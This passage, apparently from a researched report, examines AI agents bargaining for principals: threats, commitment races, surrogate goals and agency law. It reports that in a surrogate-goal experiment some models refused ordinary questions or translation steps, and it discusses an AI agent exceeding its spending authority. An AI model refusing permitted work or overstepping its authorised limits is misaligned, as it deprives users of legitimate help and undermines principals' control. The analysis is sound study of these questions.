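An agent can also lose money by responding sensibly to whatever it sees. In another of their examples, each cell lists Row's payoff first.

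| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with L whatever Row does, so Row expects L, plays D and gets 2. Now suppose Row sends an agent that always inspects Column's choice and gives the best reply, and Column knows this. Column would get 1 from choosing L, because the agent would play D, and 2 from choosing R, because the agent would play U. Column therefore commits to R, and Row gets 1 instead of 2.

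CDT and ordinary EDT both recommend U once the agent has seen R. An updateless agent could instead adopt the policy of playing D whatever it sees. If Column can read that policy, his best choice is L, and Row gets her 2 back. If he can't read it and plays R, Row gets nothing. In this game, letting Column read the agent helps the principal if the agent keeps to this policy, but hurts her if it always gives the best reply.

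An agent and its counterparty can both benefit when some of the agent's choices stay secret. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) describe two people who could earn 100 each from a joint business, where one of them protects the profits with a password. If her partner could simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money, so she would refuse to start the business and both would lose out. If the simulation reveals only that she picks a password at random, he can't use it to steal the money. They prove that in some games of this kind, both players do better when simulation reveals only the probabilities of a player's choices than when it reveals the exact choice.

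Openness between principals can also harm other people. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2009) describes two sellers with no production costs and a customer who values one seller's product at 8 or the other's at 9, depending on the customer's type. If the sellers just set prices, both charge 1. If their contracts can refer to each other, each can promise to keep its price high as long as the other's contract does the same, and to charge 1 otherwise. The customer then pays 8 or 9, and the sellers take the entire benefit of the trade. Szentes concludes that the law should prohibit such contracts in some markets.

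Szentes also finds that a contract sometimes works better if it leaves its owner some freedom. A rival who knows only the range of possible responses may find cheating less attractive than one who knows the exact response and can plan around it. A principal may therefore want to publish a rule about promises without revealing everything her agent will do.

### Confidentiality and trust

The same agent may be able to keep a principal's information confidential and help the principal be trusted. The pump maker would like the supplier to know that its agent pays promised bonuses, but not to know the highest price it would pay for the motors. These wishes don't conflict if the pump maker can prove that its agent pays the bonuses without revealing that price.

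They do conflict if the only convincing evidence is a complete copy of the agent. With the earlier figures, being trusted to pay the bonus is worth $35,500 to the pump maker. If the copy also let the supplier raise the price of the motors by $40,000, the pump maker would do better to keep its agent private, even though it would lose most of the benefit of the rushed delivery.

Secrecy can itself arouse suspicion. If a pump maker could easily prove that its agent keeps its promises, a supplier might reasonably ask why it hadn't done so. Protecting trade secrets is an innocent reason if the proof would expose other information, but not if the pump maker could prove this one fact separately.

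The two kinds of principal could use the same updateless agent, which would pay the bonus when the supplier can read its policy and keep the money when the supplier's prediction doesn't depend on that policy. But some principals would be ashamed of an agent that kept its word only when others could check. They want their agent to be trustworthy regardless of what that earns them.

The principal's intent can settle which facts to hide, because people have preferences about their budgets, costs and private lives and can state them. It is less helpful when the counterparty's ability to inspect the agent changes which response is best. Suppose a buyer offers Celine $51 and credibly refuses to go higher. If he chose that figure by studying her agent, a policy of refusing anything below $60 might have brought a better offer. The same policy would only lose the sale if he knew nothing about the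 agent. CDT recommends accepting in both cases, because the offer has already been made, while updateless reasoning may recommend refusing in the first. Celine wants as much money as possible, which is compatible with either answer, and she probably doesn't know whether the buyer had a copy of her agent.

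## Whether to yield to threats against the principal

Some counterparties threaten to harm the principal if the agent turns them down, whereas the buyer who offered Celine $51 could only walk away and leave her with the bike. An agent facing such a threat must either yield or risk the harm, and whether it usually yields can affect how many of these demands its principal receives.

### Threats, warnings and hard offers

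Suppose a stranger writes to the pump maker's agent and demands $20,000. If the company refuses, he will spend $5,000 on fake reviews saying that its pumps leak, which will cost it $60,000 in sales. This is a *threat* because he says he will harm the company unless it gives him what he wants, and he would otherwise have no reason to harm it.

A warning describes harm that the speaker isn't using as leverage. If an engineer says the pumps will leak unless the company spends $20,000 on new seals, the company gains nothing by being known as stubborn, because its reputation doesn't affect whether the pumps leak.

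A hard offer can hurt the principal as much as a threat. Suppose the supplier says it will sell its last motors to a rival unless the pump maker pays $20,000 more. If the rival has really offered that much, the supplier is only pursuing its best alternative, and a policy of refusing wouldn't deter it. If the supplier has no other buyer and would lose money by withholding the motors, its statement is much closer to a threat.

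The distinction therefore depends on what the counterparty would have done by default. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests defining the default as what a person would do if they were only maximising their own utility, but admits that the notion is vague. By that definition, a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency extorts help from egoists. Most people consider such laws legitimate, and Baumann thinks this is because the average person benefits from them. An agent ordered to refuse all threats would have to guess what each counterparty would otherwise have done, and counterparties have an incentive to misrepresent this.

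### One threat, two calculations

Suppose the agent thinks the stranger would carry out his threat 80% of the time. In thousands of dollars:

Expected loss from yielding = 20

Expected loss from refusing = 0.8 × 60 = 48

CDT recommends giving in to the threat. So does EDT in its usual form, because once the threat has arrived, refusing is no longer evidence that the agent won't receive one.

Updateless reasoning compares policies from before the message came. Suppose threateners target companies that yield half the time and companies that refuse only 5% of the time:

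Policy of yielding: 0.5 × 20 = 10

Policy of refusing: 0.05 × 48 = 2.4

Refusing is the better policy here, and stays better unless refusers face threats more than about 21% of the time (10/48). With this demand and this harm, refusing is better if threateners target refusers less than 42% as often as they target yielders (20/48).

How often refusers face threats depends on what threateners expect. Let y be the chance, in the stranger's opinion, that the company will pay. He gains 20 if it does. If it doesn't, he spends 5 on reviews in 80% of cases:

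Expected gain from threatening = 20y − 0.8 × 5 × (1 − y) = 24y − 4

This is positive when y is above 1/6. To deter him, the company must convince him that it is at least 83% likely to refuse, so a refusal policy that nobody knows about won't deter him.

Threats are easier to deter when they cost more to carry out. Baumann points out that a counterthreat that is certain to be carried out has the same effect as raising that cost. Suppose the pump maker would definitely sue over fake reviews, which would cost the stranger another $35,000 and the company $10,000. Threatening would then be worthwhile only if he thought the company was more than 62% likely to pay. However, if he posted the reviews anyway, the company would lose $70,000 instead of $60,000.

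Reputation can make the theories agree, as it did with the unpaid bonus. If news of a payment would bring further demands, yielding costs more than $20,000, and CDT also recommends refusing once the expected cost of those demands exceeds $28,000. The theories still disagree when the payment would stay secret and the person making the threat will never return, but chose his victim by predicting how it would respond.

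### Who bears the cost of refusing

The best argument for yielding is that the principal bears the harm. Once a stranger's threat has arrived, refusing more than doubles the company's expected loss, and the company can't see the threats that refusing has prevented. Some of the benefit also goes to other people who use the same model, since threateners who learn that it refuses will leave them alone too. A principal may also care more about limiting its worst loss than about lowering its average loss. A company that pays never loses more than $20,000 on one threat, whereas a company that refuses may lose $60,000. Few parents of a kidnapped child would want their agent to consider deterrence at all.

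The argument for refusing also depends on threateners choosing victims by how they expect them to respond, and some don't. If the stranger sends the same message to ten thousand companies without checking anything about them, refusers face as many threats as yielders. If both are threatened 50% of the time, the expected loss is 24 from refusing and 10 from yielding, so paying is better even under updateless reasoning.

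However, a stranger who can test a copy of the agent can find its limit, as Celine's buyer did. An agent that yields whenever yielding is cheaper will pay any demand below $48,000. If the stranger demands $47,900, the policy of yielding costs nearly $24,000 on average instead of $10,000.

Better prediction doesn't settle which side should give way. Baumann considers a threatener and an agent who can read each other's source code. The threatener might see that the agent will refuse, and so make no threat. It is just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to carrying out the threat, and that the agent sees this and gives in. The worse predictor may even have an advantage, because the better predictor can see the other side's commitments and has to respond to them. An updateless agent could decide in advance to ignore any evidence that a threat is credible. But if the threatener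 has also decided in advance to ignore refusals, the harm occurs and both sides lose.

### Racing to commit first

This problem also arises without threats. Suppose the pump maker and the supplier can earn $100,000 from a new pump if they agree how to split it. If the supplier's agent irrevocably demands $70,000 and the pump maker's agent finds out before making its own commitment, its best response is to accept $30,000. The pump maker would have preferred its agent to demand $70,000 first. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done and before thinking much about its own commitment. If both demand $70,000, neither earns anything. Hammond and colleagues call this a *commitment race*.

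Anyone who can make credible promises can also make credible threats. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's data and demands payment, earns more if it can prove that it will restore the data once paid. Some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, so principals have a reason to hand them to AI agents. Doing so removes the people most likely to notice a mistake. In a network of many agents, a few commitments could also trigger others.

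Two companies can give their agents defensible orders that together rule out every deal, even if neither company is greedy. For example, one might order its agent to refuse anything less than half the profit, while the other orders its agent to insist on recovering the company's larger investment before any split.

One suggested defence is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose an agent considers $50,000 fair and the other side demands $60,000. If the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the other side expects just under $50,000 and gains nothing by asking for more. The deal still goes through most of the time. But the agent still has to decide what is fair, and two agents with different ideas of fairness will lose some deals even though neither meant to exploit the other.

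*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could avoid a commitment race by not simulating the other side until it had committed itself. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

The prospects are better for parties who keep dealing with each other. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who repeatedly divide a surplus. Each can give up some payoff to commit to a demand, past agreements become the starting point for later talks, and incompatible demands leave both with nothing for that period. If the players are patient and commitment requires giving up little, there are equilibria in which they make fair demands in almost every period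 and waste almost nothing. The result shows that fair division is possible under these conditions but doesn't guarantee it, and it doesn't apply to a stranger who appears only once.

### What refusal policies have achieved

The United States and the United Kingdom have a policy of not making concessions to terrorist kidnappers, while some other European governments have paid ransoms. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight out of ten hostages from the European Union, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans.

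These figures describe what happens after a kidnapping, but judging the policies also requires knowing how often kidnappers target each group. If 20% of European and 75% of American hostages are never freed, refusal reduces the number of people never freed only if it cuts kidnappings of Americans by more than 73%. New America found no evidence that refusal protects Americans or Britons. Other researchers have concluded from statistical models that concessions encourage kidnapping and that governments should refuse. The survival figures are also hard to interpret, because a group that hates the United States might kill American hostages whatever the US policy is.

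In 2010, France tried to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by al-Qaeda's North African branch, and then resolved to pay fewer ransoms. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in its data came after that rescue attempt, and it attributes the increase to the tougher policy. A count of deaths before and after can't separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes, such as which groups were taking hostages. Rescue attempts are also dangerous. Pierre Korkie, a South African held in Yemen, died in an American raid in 2014, hours before his captors were due to release him for a ransom of $200,000.

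Paying can harm people outside the deal. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* discusses a West Africa study of the 90 days after ransom payments to the jihadist group JNIM. In two cases, the number or intensity of attacks rose. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but if ransom payments do lead to more or worse attacks, an agent that counts only its principal's losses will pay more readily than is good for everyone else.

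Some American states have applied the no-concessions idea to ransomware. North Carolina forbids its public bodies to pay, which a state official told The Record takes the decision "off the table" and discourages attackers. StateScoop reports that the ban covers schools and the state university, whereas Florida's excludes educational institutions. It also reports that a task force backed by the White House could not agree on whether prohibition was the best policy. Experts cited by Government Technology argue that such bans won't reduce attacks. None of these reports gives figures on attacks after the bans. The example of the stranger's threat suggests that a ban's effect depends on how attackers choose victims. A gang that checks who can pay would avoid North Carolina, but one that breaks into any poorly protected system would attack as before, and the ban would only prevent victims from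 buying their data back.

### Giving the threat a harmless target

A principal can also try to reduce the harm a threat does when the agent refuses to yield. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) proposes giving an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that threats can target instead of something the principal cares about. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she comes to care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening her life.

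The pump maker could do this in four steps:

1. It picks an act that would cost the stranger as much as the fake reviews but would not hurt the company, such as burning $5,000 of his own money.
2. It makes its agent care about preventing that act exactly as much as about preventing the reviews.
3. It lets potential threateners know, in a way they can believe.
4. If the stranger threatens to burn the money, the agent pays or refuses with the same probability as if he had threatened to post the reviews.

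The table gives the company's result first and then the stranger's, in thousands of dollars.

| | Threat of fake reviews | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | −20, +20 | −20, +20 |
| Agent refuses, stranger carries out the threat | −60, −5 | 0, −5 |
| Agent refuses, stranger backs down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The stranger gets the same result in both columns, so he loses nothing by switching. The company benefits whenever its agent refuses and the stranger carries out his threat. If the agent pays half the time, the expected loss per threat falls from 34 to 10. If it always pays, the surrogate goal makes no difference, because the stranger never has to carry out his threat.

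A refusal policy takes income from threateners, and Baumann worries that they might punish principals for adopting one. A surrogate goal gives threateners no reason to do this. But they gain nothing from the surrogate goal either, so they might keep threatening the original goal out of habit, for example with fake reviews. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the agent a little less willing to pay when someone threatens the original goal. The drawback is that a threatener who has never heard of the surrogate goal would then face an agent that refuses more often than its principal wanted.

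Credibility is the hardest condition to meet. Once the stranger has switched to threatening to burn money, the company would do best if its agent refused every time, since the fire doesn't harm the company. But if he suspects that the agent will refuse, he goes back to threatening fake reviews. As with the unpaid bonus, a CDT agent with the company's own goals would refuse to pay, which is why Baumann's basic proposal changes the agent's goals. Baumann notes that an updateless agent needs no such change, because it will take these threats seriously if that is the best policy.

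Either way, the company may discover that its agent paid $20,000 to stop a stranger from burning his own money. A manager who approved the arrangement months earlier might be furious about the payment.

Baumann describes several other ways a surrogate goal can fail:

- It can interfere with ordinary work. The pump maker doesn't want its agent to campaign against strangers who burn banknotes as art. The goal could apply only to threats, but then the agent has to distinguish threats from trade.
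- It can overlap with the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both goals at once.
- It can make threats more attractive. Posting fake reviews may be illegal, so a threat to burn one's own money could be safer to make, and the company might receive more demands.
- It can split up a group. If Alice's relatives choose different surrogate goals, someone who wants to frighten the whole family will still threaten to kill her.

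Surrogate goals may also be unstable, because an agent that truly hates money being burned has a reason to protect itself with a second surrogate goal, or to delete the first. According to Baumann, Yudkowsky rejected the idea partly for this reason. Baumann thinks that the agent could avoid this by committing not to change its goals again, and that updateless agents don't have the problem.

### Surrogate goals in language models

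Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. GPT-4 generated 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Each scenario has an ordinary threat (ScamCo will spread damaging rumours), an equally expensive surrogate threat (it will burn its own money) and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

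The agent could only give in or not. The researchers sampled each response 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in, then compared four methods of making it treat the surrogate threat like the ordinary one:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on example responses;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and responded to the translation;
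- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

Each step of the three-step procedure was a separate conversation, so the model that decided whether to pay saw only a threat of rumours and didn't know that the real threat was harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model that knew this would be less inclined to give in. The temptation to resist such harmless threats makes surrogate goals hard to believe.

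They scored accuracy by the average squared gap between two probabilities:

Error = average of (chance of yielding to the surrogate threat with the method − chance of yielding to the ordinary threat without it)²

An error of 0.001 would correspond to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning had the smallest error, the three-step procedure had a slightly larger one, and the simple prompt had a much larger one. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them.

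The ranking of the top two methods is uncertain because the researchers had no clean comparison of them on the same model. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to do the translation step, leaving usable three-step results for just 55 of its 101 scenarios.

To measure side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned in writing and by more than 10% when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

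Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some tests, mostly because it refused to answer more questions, and made GPT-4 much more likely to refuse to say whether it agreed with various statements. Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure.

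The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from November 2023, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Current models would probably follow a prompt about surrogate goals much better, so the poor results for simple prompting may no longer hold. The reason for separating the steps may still apply, because a more capable model is also more likely to notice that burning money doesn't hurt its user.

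The experiment can't show whether models yield to threats by default. In early trials, some models never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote a long prompt that told the models to maximise expected utility for the user, always give in to highly effective threats and never give in to silly ones. One example of an effective threat in the prompt is an employee who will join a competitor unless she gets a raise, which is a hard offer if she would be better off leaving than staying at her current pay. The researchers had in effect chosen the agent's policy, and the methods only had to preserve it.

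No one tested whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to targeting it. Real disputes would also offer more than two responses. For example, a company facing fake reviews could pay for honest advertising, but it isn't obvious what the matching response would be if the threat were to burn a pile of money instead.

### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

A surrogate goal is a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no party worse off, however the original conflict would have turned out. The parties can therefore accept it without agreeing on who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, rely on two assumptions instead. First, removing an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does won't change how the players play. Second,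 players play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure, meaning that one can be turned into the other by relabelling the options and, for each player, multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give the example of two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can do so by announcement or by sending its navy. Claiming the whole seaway is always worse than announcing a claim to the disputed part, so both countries will claim only that part:

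| | Announce | Send navy |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Send navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country may expect to be the one that gets 5, or may pretend to. No single compromise can satisfy both, because no outcome of the full game gives them more than 7 in total. But they can agree to play a *token game* first. Each country secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have promised to carry out whatever the agreement assigns to that pair of papers. The agreement turns each original payoff v into 0.6v + 2:

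| | Write "announce" | Write "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| Write "announce" | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| Write "navy" | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last cell, but their formula gives −4. The countries can achieve −4 if they are equally likely to share the disputed part or fight over it.

The improvement comes from options that neither country would choose by itself. If both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. If a lottery gives the first country the 8 two times out of three and otherwise swaps the payoffs, the countries get 5 and 2 on average. The token game has the same structure as the original, so each country should write down what it would have done anyway. The winner still gets 5, the loser gets 2 instead of 0, and even a clash does less harm.

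This arrangement also makes it easier to commit credibly. A surrogate goal works only if the threatener can verify what the agent cares about, which may require looking inside it. In the token game, everyone can see the pieces of paper and whether the countries kept their promises, so a court or a damaged reputation could enforce the agreement. The same paper also considers promises to give up certain options, and agreements that depend on how each party would have played by default. If all parties can credibly reveal their default play, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever some plausible outcome of the original game is wasteful. But this again requires an agent to be open to inspection, because it must prove what it would have done.

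*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that have beliefs about what the other side will do. For example, two assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses this, and the third is worth 1 to each. If both assistants insist on their own principal's favourite, nobody meets and both principals get nothing. The paper's solution is a program that first works out what would happen by default. If that outcome is wasteful, the program accepts an improvement, here the third slot, provided the other program will renegotiate to the same one.

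DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal can always choose some program that renegotiates without doing worse in expectation, provided she is certain that nobody will punish her for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, she also loses nothing by accepting improvements that give each side at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is 1 each in the meeting example. A higher minimum can't be guaranteed, because whoever insists on 3 might get it. The programs must also be able to read each other's code, which the researchers acknowledge is an idealisation.

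In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) searched 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine options per player, to see how often such improvements exist. The first row of the table covers agreements to give agents different goals, as with surrogate goals. All figures are percentages of all games.

| What the players can agree to do | Improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Players prefer different improvements |
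|---|---|---|---|
| Change their agents' goals | 6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Play a token game | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| Play a token game and burn money | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Play a token game and pay each other | 46% | 33% | 8% |

Payments make the biggest difference, but in most of the games where they help, only one player can gain. The other is no worse off but may still refuse to sign without a share of the benefit. When both can gain, payments also give the players more to argue about. When the players can only change their agents' goals, improvements are rare, but both players nearly always prefer the same one.

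Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest selling an outsider the right to any surplus. The players promise always to choose the outcome with the highest total payoff, make payments so that each ends up with the payoff the token game assigns, and give the outsider whatever is left. They split the sale price equally. Suppose that in a game of Chicken each player loses 9 in a crash and every other outcome is worth 6 in total. The outsider would get 24 if both players wrote "dare". If each does so one time in six, the right to the surplus is worth two thirds of a point on average. Such a deal exists in nearly every game where the total payoff isn't fixed, as long as some outsider will pay for it and can't influence how the players choose.

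Random games aren't a sample of real disputes, so the 46% doesn't predict how often two companies could find such a deal. The comparison between methods is more informative, and it suggests that agents that can pay each other could avoid much more waste than agents that can only adopt new goals.

Agents that make these agreements still need a bargaining policy, because the agreements preserve whatever choices the agents would have made without them. A country that would have backed down still gets the worse share, and an agent that would have paid the stranger to prevent fake reviews still pays him $20,000 when he threatens to burn his own money instead. If the pump maker never said whether to yield, its agent must decide that before it can apply the same answer to threats against a surrogate goal.

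## Binding commitments and the principal's right to revoke

Suppose the pump maker has told its agent to refuse every threat, and then the stranger's message about fake reviews arrives. Paying now has a lower expected cost than refusing, so the manager has a good reason to overrule the agent. A stranger who foresees this will send the message even if the agent itself would refuse. Promises have the same weakness, because the supplier will rush the motors only if it expects nobody to stop the agent from paying the unenforceable $5,000 bonus on Friday.

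A commitment influences a counterparty only if it will hold, but a principal normally keeps the power to change her agent's instructions. She needs that power because agents misunderstand orders and circumstances change. But an agent she can correct at any moment is only about as credible as she is, even if the agent itself reasons updatelessly and would keep every promise.

### Why renegotiation weakens a tough agent

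Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, analyse a smaller version of Koçkesen and Ok's bargain, in which a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $2 out of $3. As before, the responder gets the low offer if she bargains in person and the high offer if the proposer expects her to use a tough agent.

Suppose the responder and her agent can rewrite their contract after the offer arrives, at no cost. If the proposer offers $1, refusing it leaves them with nothing, while accepting it gives them $1 that they could split 90 cents to 10. Both prefer to accept, so they replace the tough contract. The proposer foresees this and offers $1, whether or not he could see the original contract.

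This problem is worse when the delegate is an AI agent, because the principal only has to type a new instruction to change the terms. A human delegate has to agree to new terms and may want a share of the gain.

Some of the advantage remains if renegotiation takes time. Bester and Sakovics (2001), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, study a seller who bargains through an intermediary. The intermediary can break off talks with the buyer to renegotiate with the seller, but the delay is costly, which preserves part of the commitment. They find that delegation always brings some gain if the players are patient enough, and that the gain is smaller in markets where searching for a trading partner is more efficient. AI agents can consult their principals in seconds and search widely, which suggests they will gain less from toughness than human intermediaries did.

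The advantage can also survive if the principal doesn't know what the counterparty offered. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's example, the agent keeps whatever he wins and owes the responder $2 if he accepts an offer, or 50 cents if he refuses. If he accepted $1, he would lose $1 overall, so he refuses and loses only 50 cents. If he accepts $2, he breaks even.

After an offer of $1, the agent would like to propose a new contract that lets it accept the offer and pay the responder 90 cents, which would be better for both of them than a refusal. But an agent that had secretly received $2 could propose the same contract and keep $1.10. The responder can't tell which amount the agent received, so she rejects any new contract that pays her less than $2. The agent then refuses the $1, and a proposer who expects this offers $2.

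This protection doesn't work in every game. Suppose the supplier picks one of two technical standards, and the pump maker's agent then picks one too. Matching on the supplier's favourite is worth 2 to the supplier and 1 to the pump maker, matching on the pump maker's favourite reverses these payoffs, and a mismatch is worth nothing to either. The pump maker wants an agent that insists on the pump maker's favourite whatever the supplier picks. Under the equilibrium contract, the agent collects the pump maker's payoff from the game and pays the pump maker 2 when it insists. If the supplier picks its own favourite anyway, the agent loses 2 by insisting. The agent can offer the pump maker a flat 2.5 to let it choose freely. The pump maker accepts without needing to know what the supplier picked, because 2.5 is more than the 2 it would otherwise get. The agent then matches the supplier's choice,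 collects 1 and loses only 1.5.

The difference matters for AI agents because their principals can often read the whole negotiation. A responder who can see that the offer really was $1 has no reason to distrust her agent's proposal to accept it. In such cases, an honest agent that provides a complete transcript improves its principal's oversight but reduces her bargaining power.

### What revocation ends, and what it leaves standing

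The law gives counterparties some protection against principals who change their minds. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes the American rules, and courts widely treat it as authoritative. An agent has *actual authority* to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it done. It has *apparent authority* if something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

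A principal can end actual authority by telling the agent so, even if she had agreed not to. This doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as the third party can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. Similarly, under the California Code, a good-faith deal binds the principal if the other side didn't actually know of the revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an English case from 1879, *Drew v Nunn*, in which a man presented someone as his agent and then became insane. His insanity ended the agent's actual authority, but he was still liable to a trader who had no notice of the insanity.

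Revoking an agent's authority also does not undo a contract it has already made. If the pump maker's agent signs an order for motors on Monday and the manager revokes its authority on Tuesday, the company still owes the price. If a second copy of the agent misses the message and signs another order on Wednesday, the company may owe for that too, unless the supplier knew about the revocation or should have.

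Desai and Riedl (2026) explain the purpose of such rules in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. If principals could disown bad deals and keep good ones, nobody could rely on an agent, and principals would lose most of the benefit of having one.

The pump maker could get out of Monday's order only on a ground recognized in contract law, such as certain kinds of mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that the rules for correcting errors in automated transactions are largely untested. It raises the possibility that, under these rules, no purchase by an AI agent is final until the user has had a chance to review it. If courts read the rules that way, sellers could rely much less on what an agent had agreed to.

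These rules help a principal commit to a deal much more than they help her commit to a refusal. If the responder orders her agent to reject $1 and promises the agent that she will never change the order, she can still change it. If she then accepts the low offer, the proposer has no reason to object. The rules also don't cover a bonus that was never enforceable, so the pump maker can cancel it on Friday without breaking any contract.

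A few powers are irrevocable. The main one is a *power given as security*, which protects a property right or secures a duty for the benefit of the holder or a third person rather than the principal. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell some of her property if she doesn't repay. Shareholders can also grant irrevocable proxies, which let someone else vote their shares.

In *Hawkins v. Daniel* (2022), a Delaware case about an irrevocable proxy from the 1990s, Laster explains that an owner who can't revoke a proxy loses the oversight that the power to revoke provides. Delaware therefore requires an irrevocable proxy to use clear language and its holder to have a sufficient interest of its own in the subject. The court held that this proxy would not bind an outside buyer of the shares.

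An AI agent that serves only its principal has no such interest. The pump maker could perhaps give the supplier, rather than the agent, a power to collect the bonus from the company's account, but that would secure a debt without involving the agent's judgement.

### Contracts made by something that isn't a legal agent

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law. One reason is that a legal agent must consent to act for the principal, and Desai and Riedl think software cannot consent. They recommend using agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms that engineers should prevent.

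Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add that agency law assumes one principal who controls one agent. Control of an AI agent is split among the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the application's developer and the user. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that current agency law can't adequately handle hidden principals, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

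Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, part of the state's version of a uniform law on electronic transactions, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users to contracts under such laws. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) cautions that few American statutes or rulings mention AI agents explicitly.

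After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. Desai and Riedl report that a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* suggests asking what the business led customers to believe its chatbot could do, which is the test for apparent authority. Under that test, a hidden instruction in the prompt forbidding discounts wouldn't protect the business from a customer who reasonably relied on the chatbot's offer of one.

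It is less clear who should bear the loss when an AI agent exceeds its authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who is told to spend at most $100 on a delivery and spends $150. That agent may have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money, so the user, a company behind the agent, or the counterparty has to bear the loss.

Two proposals would reduce these disputes by letting counterparties check an agent's authority directly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes digital credentials that show whether a principal has authorised the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes sending each revocation straight to the counterparties' systems, which would block further deals with that agent and record when the notice arrived. This would shorten the period in which a principal might be liable for deals she no longer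 wanted.

Such systems would also make it easier to revoke an agent's authority in the middle of a negotiation. A supplier could be sure that the agent had authority at noon, but not that the authority would last until one o'clock. The supplier would then have more reason to insist on a signed contract before doing anything costly, rather than rely on the agent's assurances.

### Paying to withdraw, and other middle courses

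A contract can let a principal change her mind at a price. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts for automated negotiators that either side can leave at any time by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. The size of the penalty sets the level of commitment, which ranges from none if the penalty is zero to complete if it is high enough.

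Suppose the pump maker has ordered motors and then finds equally good ones for $30,000 less. Cancelling the order would cost the supplier $10,000. The table shows how much each company gains or loses, in thousands of dollars, compared with keeping the order.

| Terms of the contract | Pump maker | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Free withdrawal | +30 | −10 |
| Withdrawal for a penalty of 15 | +15 | +5 |
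| No withdrawal | 0 | 0 |

Any penalty between 10 and 30 makes both companies better off than a contract that neither can leave. A lower penalty would lead to harmful cancellations. With a penalty of 2, for example, the pump maker would cancel to save 3, and the supplier would lose 8.

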